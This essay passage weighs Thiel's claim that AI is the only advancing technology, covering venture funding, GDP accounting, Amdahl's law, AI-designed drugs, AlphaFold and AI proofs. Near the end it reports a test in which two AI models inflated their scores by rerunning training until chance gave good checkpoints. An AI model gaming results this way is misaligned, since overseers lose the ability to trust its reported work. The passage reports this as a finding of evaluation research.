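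Price is the nearest thing to a common measure of how fast different technologies advance. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index tracked what companies charged for models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The lowest price for a million tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one) fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99 per cent in under two years. Battery packs took sixteen years to fall in price by 92 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to batteries, because prices often fall fastest when a product is new and some AI companies were selling at a loss, but the gap is very wide. Even so, a far cheaper chatbot may do less for living standards than slightly cheaper electricity.

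Thiel's claim to Ross Douthat that without AI "there's just nothing going on" is too strong. Solar power, batteries, rocket launches and obesity drugs have all advanced quickly since 2011, and industries outside computing have supplied at least half of recent American productivity growth. The evidence does support a milder claim, that fewer fields are advancing quickly at the same time than before 1970.

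Reusable rockets, mRNA vaccines and cheap solar panels all arrived before ChatGPT, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that other fields would stop advancing without AI. The engineers who developed them relied heavily on ordinary software, so there is a stronger case that computing as a whole is indispensable than that AI is. Other fields may come to depend on AI later.

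The fastest field is also not necessarily the most hopeful one, because hope depends on future progress, and a field that is slow today may have most of its progress ahead of it.

### Removing the winners from the count

In his Roots of Progress essay, Jason Crawford objects that if you leave out the fields that are advancing, the rest will necessarily be stagnant. Somebody in 1910 could have said that nothing was happening apart from electricity, engines and chemistry. The objection applies even more strongly to the claim about AI, which leaves out only one field and dismisses everything else.

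Crawford was also unimpressed by a test from the mathematician Eric Weinstein, who often asks people to imagine a room without its screens and explain how they know it isn't 1973. Crawford replied in The Roots of Progress that much progress happens where most people never look, in factories, hospitals, power plants and oil rigs.

Crawford's objection relies on the idea of an S-curve. A new technology usually improves or spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches a limit, so a graph of its progress looks like a stretched letter S. About 8 per cent of American homes had electricity in 1907, 35 per cent in 1920, 68 per cent in 1930 and 94 per cent in 1950, when few homes were left to connect. Performance can follow the same pattern. The DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at nearly 600, but rising drag near the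 speed of sound then limited further gains.

Progress moves from one field to another because the rewards for working in each field change. When a field levels off, another year of work brings a smaller improvement, and most likely customers already have the product. Ambitious engineers and investors then look for a younger field with more room to grow. A young field can also build on a mature one, as computing did on electricity.

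S-curves alone can't settle the argument, however, because they explain why old fields slow down but not how often new ones start. The number of fields advancing quickly at any time depends on both:

*fast fields at once = new fields per year × years each stays fast*

If each field advances quickly for forty years and a new one takes off every eight years, five will be advancing quickly at once. If a new one takes off only every forty years, there will be just one, even though each field progresses the same way as before.

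Crawford came to accept the slowdown largely for this reason, after counting five simultaneous revolutions in the earlier period but only one in the later. Counting the successes in both periods answers his own objection. He also noticed that computers now help run machines in every other industry, but he thinks earlier inventions affected other industries too, in addition to the breakthroughs in each field.

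In 2021, Crawford worried that the number of technologies still advancing might fall from one to zero. The computer was 75 years old, and he thought digital technology was due to level off. AI seems to have prevented that, at least for now. Calling AI a new technology or the latest stage of computing is mostly a choice of labels, since one large area of technology is still advancing either way.

The rest of Crawford's count is starting to look out of date. He wrote that there had been no new types of vehicles, fuels or engines since 1970. By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, and solar power was growing quickly. Neither has transformed its field as completely as the petrol engine did, so Crawford might reasonably refuse to count them yet. But the early part of an S-curve looks much like stagnation. Solar power looked negligible in 2011, when Thiel dismissed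 it. Anyone who says in 2026 that AI is the only technology still advancing could be making the same mistake about another field that is still too small to notice.

### "That which is progressing"

Thiel has offered a definition of technology that excludes fields that have stopped advancing. In 2026 he told The Harvard Salient that if we define technology as "that which is progressing", our narrow use of the word "simply reflects our narrowed range of progress".

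Under this definition a technology can never stagnate, because it stops being technology when it stops improving. Nuclear reactors would have been technology in 1960 but not in 1990. The definition would also make it true that only technology is progressing, no matter how many fields are progressing.

Thiel made this remark conditionally, to explain why people use the word "technology" as they do. If the word's meaning follows progress, it should have widened as batteries, rockets and vaccines improved. It hasn't, and in 2024 Thiel suggested that people might soon narrow it further, from information technology to AI.

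People may use "technology" to mean a group of companies. The standard industry classification for shares puts Apple and Nvidia under information technology, the makers of new obesity drugs under health care, and Tesla with hotels and clothing shops under "consumer discretionary". A newspaper that follows these categories will report a new phone as technology news and a new drug as health news, regardless of which is the bigger advance.

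### What the talk about AI shows

Thiel makes a similar inference from how much people talk about AI. The argument is that if people talk only about AI, it is because nothing else is worth talking about. Answering an audience question on Conversations with Tyler in 2024, he called the narrowing from many technologies to one a "manifestation" of stagnation.

But people would also talk mostly about AI if it merely looked more profitable, newer, or more frightening than everything else. Investors care about potential profit, and a field can advance steadily without making anyone rich. Solar panel manufacturers, for example, cut their costs, but competition forced them to pass most of the savings on to buyers, and many went bankrupt.

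Heavy investment and public interest in one technology do not show that others have stalled. In 1847, during Britain's railway mania, railway building took about 7 per cent of national income, and a great many middle-class families owned railway shares. In the same years, telegraph lines began to spread and surgeons first operated on patients under ether.

A technology can also get more attention than its progress justifies. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because it expected people to spend much of their lives in virtual worlds, and for about a year other companies talked as if this were about to happen. AI has much better results to support the attention it gets. Still, the amount of attention is poor evidence of how fast AI is advancing, and even poorer evidence about fusion or farming, which people may be ignoring for many reasons.

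### Is AI taking money from everything else?

Even if Thiel's claim is false today, it could become true if AI takes the money and people that other fields need, which economists call crowding out. The usual evidence is AI's share of venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for part-ownership. That share is large, but estimates of it vary widely by source.

According to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), AI firms raised $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion invested that year, up from a 30 per cent share in 2022. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts the 2025 share at just over a quarter. Nearly every start-up now uses AI somehow, so a broad definition can include firms that a narrow one would count as medicine or finance. For 2026, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International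 Business Times, 2026) gives worldwide figures from the data company Crunchbase, and *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives American ones.

| Source | Coverage | AI's share | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | World, 2025 | 61% | $168 billion |
| Bain | World, 2025 | Just over 25% | Not given |
| International Business Times | World, third quarter of 2026 | 64% | $57 billion |
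| Dominguez | United States, first nine months of 2026 | 82.7% | $89 billion |

The last column matters more than the shares, because AI's share can double without reducing other funding if the total grows fast enough. The total didn't grow that fast between 2022 and 2025. Crunchbase put it at around $445 billion in 2022. If everything except AI received 70 per cent of that, its funding fell from about $310 billion in 2022 to $168 billion in 2025.

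AI probably didn't cause most of that fall. Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, which made safe investments more attractive and start-ups less so. By Crunchbase's count, worldwide start-up funding then dropped by more than a third in 2023, when AI companies received less than a fifth of it. Other start-ups had therefore lost much of their funding before AI companies were raising enough to account for the loss.

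More recently, funding for non-AI start-ups seems to have grown. International Business Times reports that AI's share of funding in the third quarter of 2026 was 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier, which implies a share of 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Crunchbase put total funding in that 2025 quarter at about $97 billion, so non-AI start-ups raised roughly $49 billion then and $57 billion a year later. Crunchbase revises its figures as it learns of more deals, so the actual increase may be smaller, but there is no sign of a collapse in non-AI funding.

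Some of the money is also going to the physical fields that Thiel says have stalled. Aerospace, robotics, chip, data-centre and energy companies each raised at least $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Chauhan's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) reported $16.2 billion for hardware and $15.8 billion for healthcare and biotechnology in the third quarter of 2025. AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) lists a $1.0 billion round for Base Power, which installs home batteries, almost as much as the month's largest AI round. These categories overlap with AI, since a robotics company can be counted in both and some energy companies are raising money to supply data centres. Even with that overlap, the figures suggest that investors are still funding physical technology.

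The totals may hide a problem for small companies. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) defines megadeals as rounds of $100 million or more, and Dominguez reports that the number of deals has fallen by 23 per cent. An inventor who needs $3 million to test a new kind of pump may find fewer investors with time for her, even in a record year. But venture capital is only a small part of the money behind new technology. The world spends about $3 trillion a year on research and development, mostly through established companies and governments, and AI's share of that is certainly much lower than its share of venture capital.

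### AI's share of economic growth

Others point to AI's share of economic growth. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) gives one estimate in its title. In November, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reported a similar estimate from Torsten Slok. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so 1.3 points would be about 38 per cent of that quarter's growth.

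These estimates can mislead because statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and subtracting imports, which are part of another country's output. If an American company spends $100 million on chips made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and American GDP does not change. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips. Their contributions to growth in the third quarter roughly cancelled out. Chinn's comparison omits the construction of data centres, which adds to American output, so the true contribution is probably above zero but well below the headline figures.

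Even a perfect estimate would be of little help in judging Thiel's claim, because the figures measure spending on AI rather than what the technology has achieved. Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it, just as laying track did in 1847. EconoTimes notes that Slok himself had earlier pointed to limited gains in productivity.

The spending boom is better evidence of crowding out than the venture figures are. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the quarter, while home building fell by 3.3 per cent. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes three ways this can hurt other investment. Data centres compete for construction workers, who are already scarce in parts of the country. They also compete for chips,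 and the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent. Finally, many economists think AI borrowing accounts for most of the rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates over the past year. Baker is less sure, because investors may just expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher.

Each of these could slow a physical technology. One extra percentage point of interest on a $10 billion power station costs $100 million a year. More expensive chips raise costs for anyone who builds robots or runs a laboratory. It is also strange for computer prices to rise during a computing boom, since falling prices were the main thing that set computing apart from other fields.

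Baker's evidence shows less about invention, however. He notes that spending on structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, but that category includes offices, shops and warehouses, which involve little new technology. It also includes factories, and a boom in factory building encouraged by federal subsidies was already ending. Competition from data centres for electricians can delay housebuilding without slowing cancer research.

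### The researchers

AI could crowd out other fields by drawing away their researchers, who may be harder to replace than money. Stanford's AI Index reports that the share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to work in industry rose from 41 per cent in 2011 to 71 per cent in 2022. These people were already in AI, so their move from universities to companies doesn't show that other fields are losing researchers. Evidence for that would be chemists, physicists and engineers leaving their own subjects.

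Some scientists have certainly left other fields for AI. Dario Amodei trained in biophysics and Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before they helped found the AI company Anthropic. Other examples are easy to find, but it is hard to say what these people would otherwise have discovered. Most young scientists still work on other things. Only about one in twenty American doctorates are in computer science, far fewer than in biology. But that share would understate the loss to other fields if the people who move to AI are unusually able.

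### Can the claim make itself true?

Thiel's claim could also become self-fulfilling through a loop he described to Tyler Cowen in 2015, in which success attracts ambitious people, who produce more success. If investors and governments neglected everything except AI, other fields would slow down, and people who believed the claim would think they had been right.

Alexander Stern, an editor at the Catholic magazine Commonweal, thinks the AI industry encourages the loop on purpose. In a September 2025 article about Thiel's interview with Douthat, he argued that a sense of inevitability is central to the industry's business model, because start-ups need investors to cover heavy losses until they have won their market. Stern himself sees nothing inevitable about the rise of AI. He offers no evidence about the companies' intentions, but a company losing billions of dollars a year does benefit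 when investors think there is nowhere else to put their money.

The loop works only if a shortage of money or talent is holding the other fields back. Thiel thinks regulation is the main obstacle to new reactors and drugs. If he is right, a reactor company that spends years waiting for a licence will wait just as long even if it loses a few investors or its best young engineer to AI. So by his own explanation of stagnation, AI can do less to make it worse.

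Other forces counteract this loop. When too many people crowd into one field, other fields have less competition, and a patient investor can buy into a good battery company more cheaply. Thiel has built much of his career on this kind of reasoning. The loop is probably real but weak, and it should matter most for small companies and for students choosing a subject.

### Bits that need atoms

The AI industry has also become a large customer for physical technology. OECD figures show that AI firms focused on IT infrastructure and hosting raised $109.3 billion in 2025, about 42 per cent of the money raised by all AI firms. A good part of what investors call AI is therefore buildings, cooling equipment, cables and chips.

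The chips themselves are a feat of physical engineering. To print the finest patterns, a machine made by the Dutch company ASML fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which makes them give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors polished to within a few atoms then guide the light onto the silicon. Manufacturers started using these machines for commercial chips around 2019. People count this advance in optics as progress in bits because it went into computers, but Thiel would have to count it as progress in atoms if it had gone into telescopes or medical scanners.

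Data centres also need a lot of electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner closed in 2019 and plans to restart. Nuclear power is an old technology, but some of the money spent on electricity for data centres goes to newer ones. Fervo Energy uses horizontal drilling, which oil companies perfected in shale, to get heat out of rock that has too little natural water for an ordinary geothermal plant. It reported cutting its drilling time by 70 per cent between 2022 and early 2024, and its first project supplies the grid that serves Google's data centres in Nevada.

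AI can't remain the only technology advancing for very long, because if power stations and construction really had stopped improving, they would eventually hold AI back too.

Hans Jochen Scholl, a professor at the University of Washington, goes further in *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* and rejects the division between bits and atoms altogether. He argues that digital technology reshapes physical industries, citing logistics, energy use, precision farming and drug discovery. The line is blurry, as he says, but in all of his examples the improvement comes from computing. They therefore do little to weaken the claim that AI is the only hope, and Thiel could accept them all and conclude that computers matter even more than he thought.

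Scholl also suggests that the apparent stagnation may be a transition to a sudden leap. This could be true, but it would be hard to disprove, since any slow period might precede a leap that hasn't come yet. He is more persuasive when he blames the stagnation on institutions rather than technology. On that view, ideas are not scarce, and governments could find new sources of progress by building and approving things faster. Thiel would agree with much of this, so it is odd for him to say that AI is the only source of technological hope left.

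### Hopes that don't depend on AI

A better reply to Thiel is to point to other promising technologies. "Notes on technology in the 2020s", published at the end of 2020 by Eli Dourado, an economist who had worked for the supersonic aircraft start-up Boom, included mRNA vaccines, cheap solar power and batteries, advanced geothermal energy, electric aircraft and SpaceX's Starship rocket. He thought that most of the science already existed and that the results would depend on execution. The economist Noah Smith made a similar case that December in "Techno-optimism for the 2020s".

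These essays are useful evidence because the two men wrote them two years before ChatGPT, when they had no reason to play AI up or down. Their record so far is mixed. Solar power and batteries have done at least as well as they hoped, while electric air taxis and Starship have taken longer. Neither man emphasized the obesity drugs, which became one of the decade's biggest medical advances. That omission is rather encouraging because it suggests that even well-informed optimists fail to foresee some advances.

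Crawford put most of his hope in genetic engineering. He thought it could eventually cure diseases and lengthen lives, and he saw the mRNA vaccines as a sign that a revolution might be near. But he worried that cautious regulators, centralised research funding and public fear would hold back biotechnology as they had nuclear power. AI also faces public fear and calls for regulation, and Thiel expects both to grow, which weakens the argument that only software is safe from these obstacles.

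Stern disputes the claim for a different reason: he doubts that AI is much of an advance. He describes it as the application of enormous computing power and data to existing algorithms. This is only partly right. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months since 2012. Even if Stern were right about the algorithms, that would be weak evidence against AI's importance, since solar panels also became cheap without a single great discovery and shouldn't be dismissed for it.

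### Thiel's own unease

When a member of Cowen's audience asked in 2024 how a politician might stop AI or take control of it, Thiel questioned the premise, asking, "Why is AI going to be the only technology that matters?" If everything depends on the next generation of language models, he said, a small number of players will control the future, a prospect he found "somewhat uncomfortably centralizing".

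Thiel had hoped that technology companies would move away from San Francisco, and cryptocurrency firms had begun to spread out. But scale is such an advantage in AI that he now thought AI might save the city. Cowen asked whether open-source AI, which anyone can copy and modify, might make power less concentrated. Thiel thought it could help a little, but pointed out that the free operating system Linux had made little difference to Microsoft.

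The investment figures support his worry. American firms received about three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, and deals of more than $1 billion made up roughly half of all AI investment. Stern, who disagrees with Thiel about most things, also objects to a handful of firms having so much power, and sees it as a reason to regulate AI. Thiel told the same audience that he would still favour AI even if it replaced workers, because he thinks the alternative is so bad. But if he dislikes depending on a few companies, he has a good reason to want reactors, drugs and aircraft to advance independently of AI.

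## Can AI restart progress in the physical world?

Some people expect machine intelligence to solve the hardest problems in medicine, energy and manufacturing within about a decade. Thiel doubts that intelligence is the "gating factor", since plenty of very able people are already stuck. The evidence so far falls between these positions. AI has greatly sped up some steps of research, mostly those done on a computer, but it has not yet led to a new drug or source of energy in wide use.

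### How much would more intelligence help?

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the hopeful case more carefully than most. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he gains if people believe him, and he concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed, with millions of copies running at once. He wrote that it might exist as early as 2026, and he expects it to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival.

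Amodei doesn't think such a system would solve everything at once. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and research may gain little from extra intelligence if it lacks something else. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow the use of new inventions, and physics sets absolute limits. Amodei expects a very capable AI to run into all these obstacles at first and then find ways around some of them, for example by designing cell experiments to replace slow animal tests.

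He is most hopeful about biology because he thinks a few major discoveries, roughly one a year, drive more than half of its progress. Many are new tools, such as gene editing. He thinks better researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

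Both observations have other explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery get better laboratories and more money, which helps them make a second. CRISPR looks obvious partly because people now know which bacterial oddity mattered. Biologists worked out what the system did only after sequencing the genomes of many bacteria and viruses, so they had lacked data as well as insight.

Still, the history of chips gives Amodei some support, since companies kept progress going by adding researchers. Growth would double under Bloom and colleagues' equation if AI doubled the number of researchers. But unless AI kept adding more, growth would return to its original rate in roughly 13 years if research productivity fell at the average rate for the American economy. This calculation also assumes that an AI researcher can do everything a human researcher does, including laboratory work.

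### Institutions

Thiel's and Amodei's views on institutions overlap. Amodei lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among the inventions that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back, and Thiel relies on the same examples. In those fields, neither man has much reason to expect AI to help by itself, because a company with a better reactor design still has to wait for its licence.

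They differ more over medicine. Amodei grants that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but he thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. He has statistical grounds for this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious. Amodei points out that they authorised the mRNA vaccines for Covid in about nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. He adds that new medicines, unlike reactors, generally get used once they are available.

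Thiel told The Harvard Salient that he would drop the requirement for double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, and let people use any drug that is safe. About six years earlier he had invested in psychedelic drug companies, on the theory that blinding would fail because patients would notice whether they had taken the drug. He said the FDA saw what the companies were doing and became stricter about safety instead.

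Dropping the requirement would save years, but researchers blind their trials because patients who expect to get better often report that they have. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists FDA figures showing that only 25 to 30 per cent of drugs move on from the final and largest stage of trials. Under Thiel's rule, patients would take many drugs that don't work, and it would be much harder to find out which ones.

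This reform doesn't need AI. If Thiel is right that regulators are the main obstacle, AI alone offers rather weak hope of restarting physical progress. It could offer strong hope under the present rules only if a shortage of good ideas is also holding progress back, an explanation of the slowdown that Thiel has always liked less.

### The slowest step

Computer engineers have a formula for how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. They call it Amdahl's law:

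*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. In a hypothetical ten-year drug programme, discovery takes two years and trials and approval take eight, so *p* for discovery is 0.2. If AI made discovery instant, *p/s* would fall to zero, but the programme would still take eight years, a speed-up of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

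| Change (invented example) | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1 |
| AI makes discovery instant | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Reform halves the trials | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 1.67 |
| Both | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 |

In this example, reform saves more time than AI does, but it also makes AI more useful. Instant discovery makes the ten-year programme 1.25 times as fast before the reform, and the six-year programme 1.5 times as fast after it. People who expect a lot from AI therefore have an extra reason to want quicker trials.

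In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth repeats a comparison of giving scientists AI to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that point but complain that people end the discussion there. Some AI enthusiasts assume that superintelligence will remove bottlenecks, and some critics name a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, and look no further. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask what prevents companies from doing more drug testing by computer simulation, and how regulators might change to allow it. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI's abilities do.

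Amodei forecasts a far larger speed-up than 1.25 times. For biology as a whole to go ten times as fast, the steps that AI does not speed up must account for no more than a tenth of the original time, however fast the rest becomes. That is why he describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement, rather than just a tool for analysing data. AI might also shorten trials, for instance by identifying the patients most likely to respond.

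He can also reply that many projects can run at once, which the formula leaves out. If AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates and companies tested them all, ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year after an initial wait, even though each still took eight years. The limits would then be money, trial centres and willing patients.

Better candidates would help in the same way. By the FDA's figures, about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1, which mostly checks safety. About 33 per cent of those move on from phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30 per cent of those move on from phase 3, so about 6 per cent of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. If AI could double the success rate in phase 2, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of candidates without shortening any trial.

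### Drugs in trials

As of November 2026, the FDA has not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The best test of the idea so far is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

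*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the main paper on the drug's discovery, reports that going from finding the target to choosing a candidate took roughly 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as the industry's usual time for this stage. However, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18 months is the company's own figure. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer research, notes that the widely quoted timeline for an earlier AI-designed molecule left out the time spent building the AI model.

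Rentosertib did well in its first test on patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a trial in China that randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. Each group had only about 18 people, so chance could account for much of the difference. Insilico began a larger trial in September 2026, with about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

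Insilico chose its candidate in early 2021, so work on the target began around 2019. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, it will have taken about eleven years. At the industry's usual pace, discovery would have taken one and a half to three and a half years longer. The whole process would therefore be 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as usual, about the same as in the invented example.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. In two large trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo, and the FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. Newspapers will probably call it the first AI drug if it succeeds. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but researchers already knew about the protein the drug targets. Nimbus's head of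 research has said he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics's treatment for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau also reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but may lose this advantage later. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, when 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1 but only about 40 per cent in phase 2, close to the historical average. Very few had got that far, so the phase 2 figure could easily change. But the pattern makes sense if AI is already good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, and not yet much better than people at working out what causes a disease.

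### Proteins, materials and robot laboratories

AI's greatest success in biology is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Scientists used to need months or years of experiments to find one shape. In July 2021 DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions, and it has since published more than 200 million. In 2024 two of the program's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

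Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second. But scientists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently because they used AlphaFold's predictions to help with experiments rather than to replace them. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that companies were developing more drugs aimed at the first group.

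That is a real but limited effect for what many biologists consider a revolution in their field. Hill and Stein acknowledge that early drug development may lag by more than five years. Or knowing a protein's shape may never have been the slowest step, because a drug company first has to know that blocking the protein will help a patient.

The record in materials is more disputed. Dubach reports in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* that DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, 381,000 of them stable, and that a robotic laboratory at Berkeley made 41 predicted materials in 17 days. In 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the GNoME compounds were at once new, credible and useful. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued that the Berkeley laboratory had made no new materials, and that its software had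 probably mistaken known compounds for new ones in most of the claimed successes.

A third, worse case is a widely discussed 2024 paper by an MIT student, which claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials when they used AI. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data, which removed what had looked like the most direct evidence that AI speeds up industrial research.

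Dubach also cites a battery project in which Microsoft and an American national laboratory used AI to screen 32.6 million materials in about 80 hours, then picked 18 for closer study. Within nine months they had a working prototype that used 70 per cent less lithium. The screening took little more than 1 per cent of that time and nearly all the rest was chemistry, so an even faster search would hardly have helped. Getting from a prototype to factory production takes several more years.

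Robots could speed up the chemistry as well. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a model to an automated laboratory and let it choose the experiments. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and cut the cost of one protein by 40 per cent. This comes fairly close to the virtual biologist that Amodei describes, but the researchers had picked a problem with quick reactions and a measurable goal, and a year-long drug trial couldn't be repeated on that scale.

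Results in energy are at an earlier stage. DeepMind has trained an AI to control the superheated gas inside an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland, and Princeton researchers used a different AI to predict certain instabilities in such gas 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to prevent them. Controlling the gas is one of fusion's hard problems. Companies also need materials that survive years of bombardment by neutrons, and testing those materials requires exposing them to neutrons.

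### Proofs and experiments

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes one of the largest results. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and the next day put it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859.

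These proofs are awkward for Thiel. Mathematicians don't need a licence to prove a theorem, and it costs almost nothing to try. Some of the world's cleverest people had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so intelligence seems to have been the limiting factor there.

But in mathematics, people can also learn unusually quickly that an idea is wrong. OpenAI had a checked proof within a day, while Insilico will wait three years for its main trial results. AI has also begun to produce results in theoretical physics, such as a February 2026 proof about how gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, scatter off each other. However, AI cannot supply the accelerator data that physicists need to choose between rival theories of matter.

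Research on AI itself falls in between, since experiments need only computers but nobody can check a new method line by line. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

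Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. One wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to carefully check all of the work, which removes much of the benefit. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human paper, which was probably in their training data.

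One invention is a narrow test, and Owen and Bye stress that models have been improving exceptionally fast. But another test gave a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases where agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors who judged the results rejected both. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the gap matters for physical technology as well as software, because deciding which disease mechanism to pursue or which reactor to build is an open-ended problem.

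### Does AI make research more conformist?

Thiel also worries that AI might be clever in a conformist way. The best-known evidence for something like this comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They found about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

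As a group, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place every paper in a mathematical space where similar papers are close together, then measured how widely random samples spread. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of the space than samples of other papers. Later papers citing the same AI study were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with each other. The main cause seems to be that scientists use AI mostly on topics that already have a lot of data.

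The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI over the period, which began in 1980, so the effect on all of science must be tiny so far. It could grow as more scientists use AI, especially if good careers depend on it.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reaches a more favourable result, using over a million papers from 2004 to 2024. It counts papers as creative if they are both novel and often cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a large difference given that only a tenth of all papers can rank there. Scientists who applied existing AI tools mostly combined old ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem introduced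 more new concepts.

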